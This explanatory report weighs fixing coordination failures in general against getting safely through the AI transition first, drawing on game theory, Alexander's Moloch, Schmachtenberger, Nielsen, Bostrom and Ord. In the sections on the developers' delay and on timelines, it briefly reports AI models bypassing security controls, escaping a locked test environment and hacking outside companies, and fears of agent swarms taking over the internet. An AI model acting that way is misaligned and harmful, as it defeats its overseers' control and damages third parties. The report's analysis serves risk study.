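# Fixing coordination failures in general or getting through the AI transition first

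## What the two strategies are

Competition can push people into outcomes that none of them wanted. Fishing fleets deplete the stocks they all depend on, and states buy weapons that each would gladly give up if the others did. Companies are now building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under the same kind of competition, and writers on the long-term future disagree about how to respond. The *coordination-first* strategy is to improve humanity's general ability to coordinate, because coordination failures drive many risks at once. The *transition-first* strategy is to get safely through the *AI transition* first, the period in which AI systems go from tools under human direction to systems that match or exceed people at most work. Its supporters would leave the wider coordination problem until the world is safer and more capable.

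### Two developers and a delay

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that build the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, both delayed training new models in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January 2027 for its next model. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its security controls and reached the internet without permission. Both companies admit that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards, arguing that a careful developer loses nothing by meeting a standard that every developer has to meet.

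In a simplified case, two developers each have a new model ready, and each would rather spend another three months testing it. But each fears that the other will release immediately, take the customers, and use the money and the new model to pull further ahead. So both cut the testing short and end up with a riskier product than they would have chosen together.

People who take the coordination-first view see the AI race as one example of a general failure to coordinate. They argue that if two companies in the same city can't keep to a pace they both prefer, governments will do no better with engineered viruses or whatever technology comes after AI, so the general problem should be fixed first. People who take the transition-first view think AI is more urgent. Before working on the general problem, they want to get AI systems built safely through longer testing, research on *alignment* (making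 an AI system do what its developers or users intend), and perhaps a narrow deal among the few companies that matter.

Neither company has committed to either strategy, and most people who favor one see some merit in the other. They disagree about where scarce money, talent and political attention should go first.

### Coordination failures and multipolar traps

A *coordination failure* is an outcome, such as the two developers' shortened tests, that everyone involved likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. *Competitive pressure* is what a competitor loses, in money, power or survival, by being more careful than its rivals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

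It is harder to establish how strong that pressure is in any given case. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on Anthropic's delay, collects evidence on both sides. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably lost a good part of its several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the latest delay, of six weeks, made headlines. The rise proves little because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

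A *multipolar trap* is a coordination failure among many competitors in which whoever refuses to sacrifice a shared value loses to those who sacrifice it. The essayist Scott Alexander calls the force behind such traps "Moloch". They are traps because understanding the problem does not free anyone from it. In a comment reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*, Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI, said that individual companies and countries have an interest in moving as fast as they can, even where humanity as a whole would be better off if they slowed down.

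### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use a small model, the prisoner's dilemma, to show how sensible choices by each party can produce a result that is bad for both. Here, two developers each choose whether to test longer or rush. The numbers below show how much each developer values each result, with developer A's payoff first.

| | B tests longer | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
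| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests longer, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by rushing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A promise made beforehand doesn't change this unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

Testing alone is scored 0 on the assumption that one careful developer does little to make the world safer. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would likewise achieve little, because it would change "who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes that line at second hand.

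Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position the classic prisoner's dilemma. That may not be quite right, because developers who would "rather test longer" if they could trust each other are in a slightly different game. If the 5 in the table were a 2, rushing ahead of a careful rival would be worth less than being careful together, so A would do best to test longer if B does and to rush only if B rushes. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that B will test longer, A should do the same whenever *p* ≥ 0.5, since then 3*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Good information about the other side is enough to solve the problem in this game, but in a true prisoner's dilemma a developer who is certain its rival will be careful still has a reason to rush. The companies' public statements are not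 enough to show which game they are in, because a company has reason to present itself as trustworthy in either.

Payoffs can also shift when outsiders reward care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the original table, if recruits and customers add a bonus of more than 2 to the payoff for testing longer, rushing no longer gives the higher payoff, and the dilemma disappears. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is also very real and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,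 thinks this concession weakens the argument considerably, because if the "top" is still far from safe enough, running both races at once isn't worth it.

### Playing more than once

Developers face the same choice again with every new model. Suppose that both start by testing longer, and that each threatens to rush in every later round if the other ever rushes. Let *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. *δ* is lower when the developer is more impatient or the next round is less likely to happen.

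A developer that keeps the bargain gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A developer that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, that is, when *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. The threat is also believable, because once both are rushing, neither can gain by returning to careful testing alone. The argument doesn't depend on a treaty, a regulator or goodwill.

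But permanent rushing by both sides is also stable, however patient the developers are, so a high *δ* makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Real conditions can also break the bargain in at least four ways.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when few rounds remain. If both developers know that the tenth model will be the last, neither can be punished later for rushing it, so both rush. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The effect is milder when nobody knows the end date. A developer that cares fully about the future but sees only a 40% chance of another comparable round has a *δ* of 0.4, which is too low to sustain cooperation. Rounds currently come quickly, which helps. Tech Trenches lists an Anthropic release on 22 September 2026 and two more on 9 November.

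**Hidden actions.** Retaliation needs somebody to notice the cheating. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the cheat collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes *δ*² ≥ 0.5, or *δ* of about 0.71. Anthropic's delay would be hard to check. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the start of training, as Tech Trenches points out, and nobody outside will see the day it begins. (The blogger does believe that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.)

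A deal is harder to maintain when it has more parties. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. Two parties will both keep it about 90% of the time, but ten will all keep it only about 60% of the time. Retaliation also becomes less precise, because a return to rushing punishes the parties who kept the deal along with the one who broke it. American companies worry most about China, where, according to Axios, developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. According to Fudan University's summary, one proposal for a pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

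A larger prize for rushing makes cooperation harder, and a permanent one can make it impossible. If the prize is 50 instead of 5, the required *δ* rises to 47/49, about 0.96. Now suppose that the prize is 5 again, but a developer that rushes alone has a probability *q* of gaining an irreversible lead, so that it collects 5 in every round and never suffers retaliation. Cooperation then requires *δ* ≥ 0.5/(1 − *q*), which is about 0.67 at *q* = 0.25. Above *q* = 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because *δ* cannot exceed 1.

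Advanced AI might create all four conditions at once, and the fourth is the most specific to AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January 2026 description of AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. The large prize he had in mind was trillions of dollars a year. A final prize would more likely come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance, if the first developer to achieve it could then stay ahead permanently. Whether that developer could is an open question, and the hope for an informal bargain between developers depends heavily on the answer.

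### An agreement, an institution, an ability

People who say the world needs "more coordination on AI" may mean any of several things, and this ambiguity obscures much of the argument over the two strategies.

They may mean a particular agreement to limit one activity. Anthropic has adopted a small limit of this sort for itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. Endorsing a slower pace of development is different because it binds nobody. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed one within nine hours on 12 September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

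Others propose a standing institution with its own staff and powers. The first proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is for embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who would work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors work inside some banks. They would verify that companies keep their promises, which directly addresses the problem of hidden actions. One institution can serve many agreements, but it can also fall short of its design. Zvi writes that companies have so far given evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

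The last meaning is a general ability to coordinate. This is how readily people and organisations can find a deal they all prefer, commit to it, check that the others are keeping it and respond when they are not, whatever the deal is about. A 14-day rule for AI research does nothing for fish stocks, but easier ways to verify promises, or legislatures that could strike bargains faster, might help with fish, viruses and AI.

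The debate between the two strategies is mainly about this general ability to coordinate. Someone who puts the transition first can still campaign for an AI treaty or for embedded evaluators, because both help with getting through the transition. But they doubt that work on coordination in general will produce results soon enough, or reliably enough, to help.

*Pacing the Frontier* falls near the border between the two strategies. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI research. Zvi observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination later, not to change today's pace. It therefore asks for the ability to coordinate rather than for an agreement, but only on the pace of automated AI research.

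### Broad and targeted work

Both camps are usually concerned with *existential risk*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) explains why such risks matter so much to people who care about future generations. Humanity might last for millions of years or more, and an existential risk of *x*% takes away *x*% of the expected value of that future.

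The same dissertation distinguishes between *targeted* and *broad* attempts to shape the far future, and much of the later argument relies on this distinction. Targeted attempts aim at fairly specific effects, and Beckstead's example is stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad attempts rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail, as when a donor improves the education of talented young people. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with something like teaching children to be good stewards of the future in between. The abstract of his talk from the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013), describes a choice close to the one in this report, between focusing on specific pivotal challenges and strengthening humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

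Transition-first is a targeted strategy. Coordination-first is broad, but not as broad as a strategy can be, since it focuses on one human capacity and leaves education, science and economic growth to others. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, on the EA Forum, separates the number of causal paths by which an intervention can reach its goal from the number of steps in each path. Promoting peace lowers existential risk along many long paths, while handing out bed nets saves lives along one short path. An international treaty on AI would have few paths but many steps, because it would take years of diplomacy and address a single danger. A strategy can therefore be slow and indirect without being broad, as some transition-first projects are.

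Those delays matter because some of the people closest to the technology think little time is left. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet. These judgements come from a man whose company sells the technology, and Tech Trenches also quotes him as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successor.

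## The case for treating competition itself as the root problem

People who want to fix coordination first worry that getting through the AI race safely would leave the same competition in place for the next technology. Scott Alexander gave the best-known version of this worry.

### Alexander's traps

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) takes its title figure from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for a cruel industrial civilisation. Alexander asks why bad systems last when everybody who lives in them hates them. He answers that a system can produce a result that nobody in it wants, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

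One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profit. If every farm runs a filter for $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while his neighbours drop to $699. The neighbours notice and switch theirs off too, and the lake ends up as dirty as before.

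Another example involves no calculation. A few rats land on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until the island is full. Some then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and their descendants slowly replace the artists. No rat decided to abolish art, and a group that tried to bring it back would die out.

Both are multipolar traps, in which competitors give up something they all value to gain an edge, then lose that edge once everyone has done the same. Alexander also describes milder traps, where competition doesn't ruin anyone but still blocks improvement. Members of Congress, for example, do well by pleasing their own districts, whatever happens to the country. When Alexander wrote, only 9% of Americans approved of Congress, yet 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person.

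Life is better than we would expect if the traps are so common. Alexander credits four things with holding the traps back, and he expects technology to weaken all four.

| What holds the traps back | How it works | How technology could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | The first creatures to reach a dead whale on the sea floor live well until others arrive | Digital minds that copy themselves could use up any surplus |
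| Physical limits | A slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them | Machines need no food or sleep |
| Competition that rewards pleasing people | A coffee plantation has to satisfy its customers and attract pickers | A robot that picks coffee makes the pickers unnecessary |
| Coordination | Governments punish polluters, and students shun cheats | Untraceable markets escape the law, and a superhuman AI could overpower everyone who tried to restrain it |

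Of Alexander's examples, the coffee plantation is the closest to present-day AI. Markets and elections have served people fairly well because companies need workers and customers, and politicians need voters. Alexander fears that this dependence will end once machines can do the work, and that nothing in competition itself would then protect the people who are no longer needed. He argues that competition leads in this direction but doesn't say when it will get there. He ends by hoping for a single superhuman "Gardener" to look after human values, rather than calling for ordinary reform.

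### Why one danger at a time may not be enough

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, makes the stronger claim that a civilisation that keeps competing using ever more powerful technology will destroy itself. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he builds the argument starting with animals.

Lions and gazelles compete, but neither gets far ahead. Mutations arise in both at similar rates, and whenever lions get faster, the faster gazelles survive to breed. The strongest lion is at most about twice as strong as an ordinary one, so even a lion that killed everything it could would do limited damage.

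Humans escaped this balance through tools. Somebody who understands why a sharp stone cuts can make a sharper one without waiting for a mutation, and the prey has no time to adapt. Schmachtenberger compares this to a lion that suddenly becomes a thousand times faster, eats every gazelle and then starves. The gap in power among humans has also widened. He suggests that the leader of a great power can kill perhaps billions of times more people than an ordinary citizen.

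He then adds rivalry, meaning any contest where a group can get ahead at the expense of outsiders or a shared environment. A new weapon or a new way of fishing gives its owner an advantage for a while. Rivals copy it and improve on it, so everyone becomes more powerful and the contest continues. On a finite planet, harm that grows with power must eventually exceed what nature or society can absorb. Earlier civilisations also collapsed, but only locally. In an interview with Future Thinkers, he says supply chains now connect the whole world, so a collapse would be a collapse of everything.

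He doesn't believe anyone can undo the technology, so he thinks we have to deal with the rivalry instead. Sustainable Human's *How Not to Go Extinct* quotes him as saying that "we either figure out anti-rivalry or we go extinct".

Schmachtenberger calls the shared causes of many dangers *generator functions*. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* names two. One is rivalry multiplied by fast-growing technology. The other is the way human-made systems, which can't repair themselves, use up the living systems they depend on. A fishing industry, for instance, can buy bigger boats but can't make a new ocean. The text traces both to a mismatch in knowledge. People have learned through science how to cause things, but they have no equally solid ethics for deciding what to choose, so they fall back on playing to win.

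If competition is the root problem, preventing one particular war or AI disaster delays catastrophe only briefly, because another danger from the same source will soon take its place. In an invented case where this holds, civilisation faces ten independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of destroying it in any year. The average wait for a catastrophe is about 10.5 years. Removing one danger extends that to only 11.6 years, whereas a general improvement that halves all ten risks extends it to more than 20.

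Now suppose that one danger has a 9% chance each year and the other nine have 0.1% each. The average wait is still roughly 10 years. Halving every chance still raises it to about 20 years, but removing the big danger raises it to more than 110. So the argument for working on the common cause is strong if the dangers are of similar size, or if new ones of similar size keep appearing, and weak if one is much larger than the rest. Schmachtenberger's examples make it plausible that the dangers share a cause, but they don't show that the dangers are of similar size.

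Schmachtenberger's second reason for treating competition as the root problem is that regulation tends to fail wherever a lot of money is at stake. The companies that profit most from causing harm have a strong incentive to weaken the law against it, and the most money to spend on doing so. His host, Jim Rutt, raised the more moderate alternative of getting money out of politics, making polluters pay for the damage they do, and managing shared resources the way successful communities documented by the economist Elinor Ostrom did. Schmachtenberger replied that such reforms can't succeed even in principle, because markets and governments each have structural features that lead to trouble. His point about lobbying falls far short of showing this. Rich industries often weaken laws, but that doesn't mean they always succeed, and a weakened law can still prevent a good deal of harm.

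### Metacrisis and third attractor

Climate change, arms races, engineered diseases and dangerous AI are separate crises, and each can make the others worse. Schmachtenberger and those who share his outlook use the word *metacrisis* for the whole situation these crises form. The crises have in common a civilisation whose power grows faster than its ability to use that power wisely. Some writers mainly blame bad incentives for this. Others blame deeper cultural assumptions, such as the belief that more technology and wealth are always good, or that people are rivals by nature.

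Schmachtenberger thinks that controlling a dangerous technology creates a danger of its own. Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* presents what he sees as the two most likely outcomes, chaotic breakdown and oppressive control. He calls them attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* describes how measures against either one lead towards the other. For example, if a skilled amateur could build a deadly virus at home, a government could prevent it by watching every home, but it would then have the means to crush any opposition. If citizens forced it to stop watching, an amateur might then build the virus.

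The *third attractor* is his name for a future that avoids both. He describes it mostly by what it must not be. On this view, a plan for dealing with AI would fail if it averted disaster by giving a few people permanent control over everyone else.

### Nielsen's recurring problem

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He worked on AI in the early 2010s and came to doubt whether he should have. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), he argues that the central problem of the century is how civilisation develops alongside its own inventions. Superintelligence is one case of this problem, along with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and deliberate changes to the climate.

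Deeper understanding gives small groups more power to help and to harm. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks it would find the search much easier now. He worries most about *recipes for ruin*, his term for simple, cheap instructions that would let a few ordinary people do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He expects scientists to find one eventually if discovery continues under present institutions, and superintelligence to make that happen sooner.

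Nielsen admits that the past is more encouraging than this suggests. Over the last four centuries, individuals have become far more powerful while violence between people has fallen. He treats safety as something a society supplies through laws, norms, research and trust, and can undersupply. A company earns money from a better product, but much of the benefit of a safer world goes to people who never pay for it. His remedy, *coceleration*, is to speed up safety along with technical ability, including the kinds of safety that markets won't pay for or will resist.

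Nielsen's argument supports coordination-first only in part. A doomsday cult isn't motivated by competition, so ending rivalry between companies and states would not stop it, although less hurried research might leave it fewer recipes to find. This counts against the claim that every man-made catastrophe comes from the same two sources. Nielsen also says that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the wider problem to future generations. He believes that the problem is general and that AI makes it urgent, and a supporter of transition-first could agree with both points.

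### What would have to change

Together, these writers ask for a large change in incentives, so that people no longer get ahead by harming others. On the lake, a farmer who pollutes would have to lose more than the $299 he gains. Schmachtenberger wants the same for whole economies, which would have to reuse what they consume and do without endless growth. He thinks separate nation-states and private balance sheets help sustain rivalry, so a better pollution tax would fall far short of what he wants.

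People would also need to agree on the facts. Farmers who disagree about whether the lake is dirty won't agree on filters, and AI developers won't agree on how long to test a model if they disagree about its dangers. *Homegrown Humans*, Civilization Emerging's description of an interview with Schmachtenberger, lists social media's damage to public understanding among his main concerns, along with the need to reinvent democracy.

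That last item points to new institutions, which would have to make collective decisions quickly and well without becoming the oppressive power that the third attractor is supposed to avoid. They would also have to include everyone, leaving no outside group to compete against. In Schmachtenberger's account, every earlier advance in cooperation helped one group beat another, as when a better-organised state conquered its neighbours.

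Each of these changes depends on the others. Voters who can't agree on the facts are unlikely to build better institutions, and companies that profit from confusion have little reason to end it. A supporter can take this as a reason to work on all the changes at once, but it is also a reason to expect slow progress.

### Are the traps as strong as they look?

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil as Artir, went through Alexander's examples one at a time and found most of them much less frightening than Alexander makes them out to be. His post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander's conclusions depend on assuming people are 100% selfish, and that lowering the figure to 95% is almost enough to avoid those conclusions.

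Ricón starts with a country that Alexander invented, where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or complains. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares to break it. Ricón argues that somebody will tell their family over dinner that the system is senseless, and the family won't kill them for it. The secret agreement will then spread among trusted friends until the rule collapses. This argument is convincing wherever people can talk privately with others they trust, which is nearly everywhere.

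Slight unselfishness achieves less on the lake. Suppose a farmer is 95% selfish, meaning he values a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents. His filter saves him $1 and saves each of 999 neighbours $1, so it is worth about $51 to him, but it costs $300. He would have to value each neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to buy the filter unprompted. Whether slight unselfishness changes the outcome therefore depends on how much the right thing costs, and in the AI race it may cost billions of dollars.

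Ricón has a better answer for the lake, one that doesn't depend on the farmers being kind. The farmers write a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 sign it, and a court fines anyone who later switches off a filter. Each farmer gets $700 by signing and nothing by refusing, because a single refusal makes the deal fail and the lake stays dirty. One farmer could still hold out for a bribe, but Ricón notes that a bribe would only move money between farmers, leaving the lake just as clean.

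The contract works because a court already exists to enforce it. A national government could likewise enforce a deal between two American developers who each agreed to test for longer if the other did. Ricón has shown that people can escape a trap without remaking civilisation when somebody can enforce a deal. Alexander is unlikely to disagree, since he counts governments and courts among the things that hold the traps back. The hard cases are those where nobody can enforce a deal, such as one between the United States and China, because no court can reliably fine either country.

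Ricón also doubts that real competition is as merciless as the examples imply. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were once such bitter rivals that many people at PayPal worked 100-hour weeks. But in March 2000 the two companies agreed to merge because they feared a financial crash would ruin them both. He also cites studies that found no race among governments to attract business by cutting pollution standards, though there was some evidence of one in labour protection.

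Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Amodei's "Race to the Top", also argues that perfect competition, in which anyone who spends a penny more than necessary goes under, is rare. Alexander's harshest examples depend on something close to it, and Mowshowitz also considers Alexander's list of ways out incomplete. The AI industry partly supports this. Amodei says Anthropic lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos, but the loss didn't ruin the company. A company that can survive such a loss can choose to be careful, at least for a while.

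Defenders of the diagnosis have two replies. First, Alexander claimed that technology is removing the slack Mowshowitz describes, not that the traps have already closed, so we can learn little from slack today about a world where machines do most of the work. Second, Schmachtenberger's argument doesn't need perfect competition. Two nuclear powers with comfortable budgets and room for generosity could still destroy each other within a week.

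Ricón allows for the first reply. His optimism does not cover a badly designed superintelligence or competition among software copies of human minds. He writes that people are mostly safe from such traps until one of those arrives. That was reassuring in 2015, but for a reader who expects superintelligence within a few years, it amounts to an argument for working on AI first.

### Objections from effective altruists

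Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument, share Schmachtenberger's concern about existential risk but have mostly ignored the metacrisis. When a sympathetic newcomer asked them why in 2023, they said they disliked the jargon but also gave other reasons.

One participant agreed that coordination problems deserve more attention, but they made him pessimistic because reform depends on companies, government departments and movements that work well, and the lack of these is the problem reform is meant to solve. He would rather support the organisations that still function and build new ones beside them. Defenders of reform answer that AI safety faces the same obstacle. Researchers may find a way to make one company's model safe, but they still need a functioning legislature to make every other company use that method. This is a fair reply to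 anyone who thinks the transition-first strategy can avoid politics, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, and passing a single law requires much less of a broken system than building a new civilisation does.

The same participant said he would probably make this work his top priority if he expected advanced AI to take longer. Another, who had once been keener on the movement, wished these conversations had begun a decade or two earlier, since culture changes slowly and AI now seemed close. He also objected to treating all the threats as equal, the assumption that explains the difference between the two sets of invented numbers above.

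A fictional dialogue by a writer on the metacrisis side gives three answers on timing. AI may take longer than people in San Francisco think, so somebody should prepare for that. Culture can change quickly, as teenage slang does. And AI itself might speed up the change. The first answer is sound, but it only justifies having some people work on the problem. The second is weaker, because people can adopt new slang without giving up an advantage, but the winners would have to give one up to adopt a new attitude to rivalry.

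Several critics complained most about the lack of a testable remedy. One drew a contrast with approval voting, which lets voters back as many candidates as they like. A city can adopt approval voting and compare the results with earlier elections, but nobody has said what result would show that the metacrisis was easing. Another critic was 85% confident that *Game B*, a related movement for a society free of such traps, has no tangible way to learn whether it is succeeding. He was also 75% confident that civilisations like ours are not bound to destroy themselves. Looking for a single cure may also be a mistake, since one measure that fixes five problems is less likely to exist than five measures that fix one each.

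Supporters concede part of this. One of them, who works on a project to make news media more truthful, admitted that he didn't know how to measure its success. They say that the field is still working out what the problem is, and that demanding measurement early favours narrow projects over important ones. Some suggest things to try, such as tools that help strangers trust one another, or online consultations like those Taiwan's government has used to involve citizens in policy. These could be tested, and they are much more modest than ending rivalry. The dialogue's advocate for the metacrisis, asked to rate it as a cause, gives it ten out of ten for the size of the problem, nine for neglect, and two for the chance of progress.

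## The case for getting through the AI transition first

Supporters of transition-first think humanity has far less than a century to keep trying to fix coordination failures in general, which makes the poor chance of progress matter more. They can accept most of what Alexander and Schmachtenberger say about competition and still work on AI first, because a civilisation that gets through the transition can return to the general problem with better tools, while failure would rule out another attempt. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and thinks it is deeply unclear whether human institutions are mature enough for it.

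### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk, which helps explain why the order of work might matter. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* is one that people face once, in passing from one condition to another, and it doesn't generally grow if the passage takes longer. People have a reason to escape a state risk quickly, but whether to hurry through a step risk depends on whether the step gets safer with time.

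*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk jumps at that point and then probably stops growing, because either a catastrophe has already happened or the superintelligence can prevent all other catastrophes.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Suppose that wars, engineered diseases and other non-AI threats carry a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe each year, which adds up to about 18% over a century. Suppose also that the AI transition carries a one-time 20% risk, and that success permanently ends the other threats. Going ahead now gives an 80% chance of survival. If a 20-year delay would halve the transition risk, waiting would add about a 4% risk of catastrophe from the other threats but still raise the overall chance of survival to about 86%.

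Waiting wins here, but fairly small changes reverse the result.

| What changes | Survival if we go now | Survival if we wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 86% |
| The delay makes AI no safer | 80% | 77% |
| The background danger is 1% a year | 80% | 74% |
| During the delay, a careless rival has a 50% chance of going first, at 40% risk | 80% | 72% |
| Success doesn't end the background danger (survival over a century) | 65% | 74% |

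The delay is worthwhile only if it brings the transition risk below about 17%. It also stops being worthwhile if the background danger exceeds about 0.6% a year, or if the careless rival's chance of going first exceeds about 22%.

The last row matters most for choosing between the two strategies. If a successful transition leaves the other dangers in place, survivors still face them every year, and general reform is still needed. If it ends them, reducing the transition risk helps far more. Halving that risk during the 20-year wait adds almost 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, while halving the background danger over the same 20 years adds less than 2. But this comparison assumes that better coordination would do nothing to reduce the transition risk, which a supporter of fixing coordination first would reject.

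### When to stop waiting

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a rule for how long to delay. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) Let *S* be the chance that civilisation lasts until a given year without superintelligence, and *p* the chance that a launch in that year would go well. The overall chance of success is *S* × *p*. Waiting another year reduces *S* by the background hazard *h* and, if research goes well, raises *p*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* grows by a proportion larger than *h* each year.

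If the launch risk falls at a steady rate *λ* (lambda) and the background hazard is *h*, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches *h*/(*λ* + *h*). With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 1%. In the invented example above, where it takes 20 years to halve the risk, the threshold is about 5.5%. Reaching it would take about 37 years, and launching then would give an 88% chance of survival overall.

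The rule also shows how the transition could go wrong when each party follows it separately. A government that fears for its own survival will use a higher hazard than humanity's as a whole. If it sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, it will launch once the risk from AI is down to 9%, long before that risk reaches the 1% that would be best for everyone. Sharing a safety technique could then do harm, because a technique that lowers the risk from 15% to 8% would lead this government to launch when it would otherwise have waited. So supporters of transition-first also have a reason to want agreements between governments, at least about AI.

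Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for much shorter delays. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have risky surgery, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. When he adds the option of waiting for better safety research, the best delay is less than ten years in most cases. An early launch is favoured if research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting gains little. In many cases, he recommends moving quickly to the ability to build AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

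In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance faster, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% figure depends heavily on Bostrom's choice to consider only the interests of people already alive and leave future generations to later work. Most supporters of transition-first do count future generations, and a few decades of delay then matter very little compared with a permanent loss. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that humanity loses access to about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies with each year of delay.

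### Ord's order of tasks

Ord gives that figure in *The precipice* (2020), where he also proposes a three-phase strategy for humanity. The first phase is to reach *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second is the *Long Reflection*, when people take their time to work out what kind of future they want. The third is to achieve that future. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's reason for this order, which is that we will have "room to breathe" once humanity's potential is secure.

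The first phase is demanding because even a small risk adds up. *What is existential security* reproduces Ord's example of a civilisation that holds its risk at 1% per century. That civilisation would last 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time humans have existed. But if it cut the risk by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore thinks of risk as a budget that all generations have to share.

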